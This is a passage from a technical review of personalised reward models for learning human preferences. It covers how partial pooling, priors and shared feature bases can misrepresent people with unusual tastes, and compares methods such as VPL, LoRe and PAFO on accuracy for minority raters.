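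Learning the strength of pooling from data corrects excessive shrinkage caused by underestimating how much people vary. In the radio example, the estimate turns negative after more than 2/τ² demonstrations. If the true variance between people is 1 and the learner estimates this correctly, two demonstrations bring the estimate to zero and a third makes it negative. But learning the variance hardly helps a rare exception, because adding one person with a true weight of −2 to 999 typical people raises the variance only from 0.25 to about 0.26.

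A prior with heavier tails suits rare exceptions better. Under a Gaussian prior, the pull towards the mean grows in proportion to the distance from it. Under a Cauchy prior with scale c, the pull at distance u is

2u / (c² + u²),

which weakens once u exceeds c. With a Cauchy prior centred on +1 and a scale of 0.5, the most probable weight after the same four demonstrations is −1.1. The disadvantage is that a typical owner whose first four demonstrations are misleading will also get an extreme estimate.

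If many people share the unusual taste, a mixture prior can represent them as a group. Suppose 95 per cent of owners have weights centred on +1 and 5 per cent on −2, with a variance of 0.25 in each group. After four demonstrations that average −2, the probability that this owner belongs to the smaller group rises from 5 to 66 per cent, and the expected weight is −1.2. Groups can differ in more than their weights. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* points out that people may differ in which model describes their behaviour, as well as in its parameters.

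Researchers can also define groups in advance. *Computational neuroscience across the lifespan* describes a nested prior that pulls each person's estimate towards the mean of their age group as well as towards the overall mean. This helps the estimate for a child whose preferences are typical of children, but it pulls an unusual child's estimate towards those of other children.

### Concerns outside the shared basis

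More data cannot correct an error caused by a frozen basis. If the components represent only tidiness and quiet, the reward will have no term for an owner's hatred of the smell of bleach, however many demonstrations there are. ELIRL's sparsity penalty can also keep dropping a weak concern even when the basis includes it.

Pooling can create such a gap by discarding the features on which people disagree. To test this, Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model without rater identities, then refitted its final layer to ten choices from each of 500 simulated newcomers. This did not improve its predictions of the newcomers' other choices. The reward-feature model, trained with rater identities, reached about 70 per cent accuracy.

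Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without rater identities cannot capture how much the population varies. But overfitting may also have contributed to the result, because the ordinary model had to fit about two thousand final-layer weights to ten choices, while the reward-feature model fitted only 32. In the later test, which used existing reward models in place of people and 50 choices from each newcomer, the reward-feature model still matched or beat the refitted layer in most cases.

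Even with rater identities, a model may learn to ignore differences between people. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed a model with two networks. An encoder turns a person's choices into a probability distribution over a code z, and a decoder uses z and an answer to compute that person's reward. Training maximises

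average log P(choices | z) − β KL(q(z | choices) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term measures how well the code helps to predict the person's choices. The second penalizes the difference between the distribution of the person's code, q, and a standard Gaussian shared by everyone. This penalty is zero when every person's code has mean 0 and variance 1, but such a code contains no information about the person. If the decoder can predict most choices from the answers alone, training can settle on this solution, and the model then assigns the same reward function to everybody.

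In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that this happens in practice. In one test, they gave the encoder a user's choices and then the same choices reversed, as if made by someone with exactly opposite tastes. When training had failed, the encoder produced the same code for both.

They also simulated four types of user, who valued helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. No dimension of the code varied noticeably between users with either of two language models or at any of three values of β. With the larger language model, accuracy was 57.1 per cent, compared with 57.4 for a single reward. With only two types of user, the code did vary at most settings, but accuracy was still about the same as with a single reward, so a code can differ between people without helping to predict what they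 want.

Kim and Kim addressed this by using reversed choices during training. They added a loss term that encourages the encoder to give a person and their imagined opposite codes with opposite means and equal variances. They also changed how the networks compute and use the code. Together, these changes raised accuracy on the four types to 62.2 per cent with the larger model.

A personal remainder can help when the features record a concern but the basis omits it, because more demonstrations can then slowly correct an error that would otherwise be permanent. Suppose each reward is a combination of shared components plus a remainder with variance 0.1 on every feature, and the noise variance is again 4. For a concern that the components leave out entirely, the estimate recovers a fraction n/(n + 40) of the measured weight after n demonstrations, which is a fifth after ten and half after forty.

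A person's remainder, the part of their reward specific to them, has to be able to represent concerns that the shared components cannot. In the model of Eldagla and colleagues, the remainder only changes the person's weights on those components, so it cannot represent a new concern. If the existing features don't capture the concern either, the learner needs a new feature, such as one that the person teaches with a feature trace. Adding that feature as a separate component leaves earlier people's rewards unchanged.

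### Restrictions on the coefficients

A basis can include what a person cares about and still fail to represent them if the model doesn't allow the weights they need. LoRe, for example, allows only non-negative weights, so it cannot represent a newcomer who dislikes everything its components reward, however many choices that person makes.

Eldagla and colleagues measured the effect on 60 simulated people with positive and negative preferences. These people disagreed about which answer was better in 37 per cent of the distinct pairs. With one component, LoRe predicted 50.9 per cent of new choices, about the same as guessing, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89.0 per cent, also with one component. With two components, LoRe predicted 88.8 per cent, because one component can then be the reverse of the other.

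The remedy is therefore either to allow negative weights, as Freedman does, or to learn components for both directions of each taste. Negative weights make the components harder to interpret, because any invertible mixture of them then fits equally well. Learning both directions works only if the training data include people whose tastes run each way.

This restriction may exclude few people in practice. In five separate runs, Eldagla and colleagues fitted one component with unrestricted weights to the real choices of 200 people in Community Alignment. Only 13 of the 1,000 personal rewards pointed in the opposite direction to everyone else's.

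Another restriction calculates a person's coefficients from recorded attributes such as age and education. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) gives the example of explaining what a star is. Someone interested in science may want to hear about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old is more likely to prefer "a giant glowing ball in the sky". Attributes let the model make a reasonable guess about a newcomer who has made no choices. They also help when the training data come mostly from students but the users will be young children. But two people with the same attributes always get the same reward. To serve a five-year-old who wants to hear about plasma, the model would need a personal term that depends on that child's own choices.

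### How minority raters fare

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models serve people with uncommon preferences, using two simulated populations. In PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15 per cent of users whose preferences had the least support among the others. In DSP, each user had one of five types of preference, and the minority was three types with 5 per cent of users each. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

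| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Variational codes | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| Learned code for each user | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

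The single reward's overall accuracy of 71.7 per cent on DSP hid its errors on minority users, for whom it predicted the wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time. Personalisation did not reliably help minority users. On PersonalLLM, group preference optimisation, which learns a representation of each user from their choices, was slightly more accurate than the single reward for the majority but far less accurate for the minority.

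When Zhao and colleagues took a model trained on everyone and continued training it only on minority data, its accuracy for the minority rose to 86.7 per cent on PersonalLLM and 82.7 per cent on DSP. The minority's preferences were therefore predictable from the data, but joint training had not captured them. The specialised model was much worse for the majority, at 74.5 and 49.4 per cent.

PAFO tries to keep the benefits of specialisation in one model. It trains a specialist for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the relevant specialist's preference probabilities while also predicting the users' actual choices. It needs group labels only during training. Compared with a similar model without specialists, it improved accuracy for the minority by nearly five points on both datasets without lowering it for the majority. Giving minority data extra weight also helped the minority,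 but lowered accuracy for the majority by two points on DSP. The groups were easy to define because the researchers had constructed the populations, but a person whose tastes match no group would have no specialist.

Accuracy doesn't have to differ greatly between groups. Zhang and colleagues sorted users into persona groups of very different sizes when they tested P-GenRM. Its accuracy was 65.2 per cent when every group counted equally and 65.3 per cent when every choice counted equally. Accuracy varied moderately between groups, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. But this test can't detect when the method assigns an unusual person to an unsuitable persona, because the other members of the group dominate its average.

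*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy for each user as well as the average, to expose such cases. A user's accuracy is unreliable when it is measured on only a few test choices, so a trend across users can be more informative. Zhao and colleagues fit a line relating each user's accuracy to how widely others share that user's preferences. On PersonalLLM, the slope for the single reward was 0.77, so a user whose preferences had 10 points more support from others had accuracy about 8 points higher on average. PAFO reduced the slope to 0.42.

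Retesting a person's reward as they provide more data can also help identify the cause of an error. Error due to shrinkage keeps falling, while error due to a missing component or a forbidden weight levels off.

### What separate fits get wrong

Supporters of partial pooling reply to sceptics that separate fits also get people's preferences wrong, and usually for more people. They don't defend a single reward for everybody, which did badly throughout the simulations of Tran and colleagues. In the radio example, if the assumed Gaussian population is correct and everyone gives four demonstrations, separate fits get the sign of the preference wrong for about 18 per cent of people, and partial pooling for about 2 per cent. But that 2 per cent includes almost everyone who dislikes the radio, whereas the errors from separate fits are spread across the population.

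The disadvantage of fitting each person separately depends on the amount of data. With all 138 choices from each person's first session, Scheibehenne and Pachur's separate and hierarchical fits predicted the second session about equally well. With a random tenth of those choices, the hierarchical fits were about 4 per cent more accurate. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* used a population model for a related reason. In simulations of people who choose inconsistently, as the human participants seemed to, one person's choices were not enough to recover their parameters precisely.

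Work on language models suggests the same. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compared a shared basis with a separate reward model for each user. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the shared basis was 10 to 15 per cent better at ranking new pairs than a single reward for all users, while separate models did poorly. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) used reward models to choose among several generated texts for each user. On product reviews, models trained on one user's data chose worse than a model trained on everyone's. Both did far worse than a perfect reward model could have, so the pooled model also missed much of what the users wanted.

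Some datasets may also contain few individual preferences for pooling to hide. Eldagla and colleagues predicted each person's choices with the reward fitted to that person and with the reward fitted to a randomly chosen other person. Among simulated people with planted preferences, a person's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. Excessive shrinkage does not explain the Community Alignment result, because removing the penalty on personal remainders made no difference. The remainders also did not improve predictions for the 141 people who had at least 200 pairs each. The remaining explanations are that individual preferences are weak or that the embeddings miss them.

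Knowing a person's preferences can help a judge a great deal when those preferences determine which answer is better. On the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, the best judges scored 70 to 75 per cent without information about the user, and a judge given the user's own criteria scored 98 to 99 per cent. They built each pair of answers to differ on those criteria, so the gap does not show how often such preferences decide ordinary choices. Still, it suggests that a person's stated criteria can add information that a pooled reward lacks, provided the person can say what they want.
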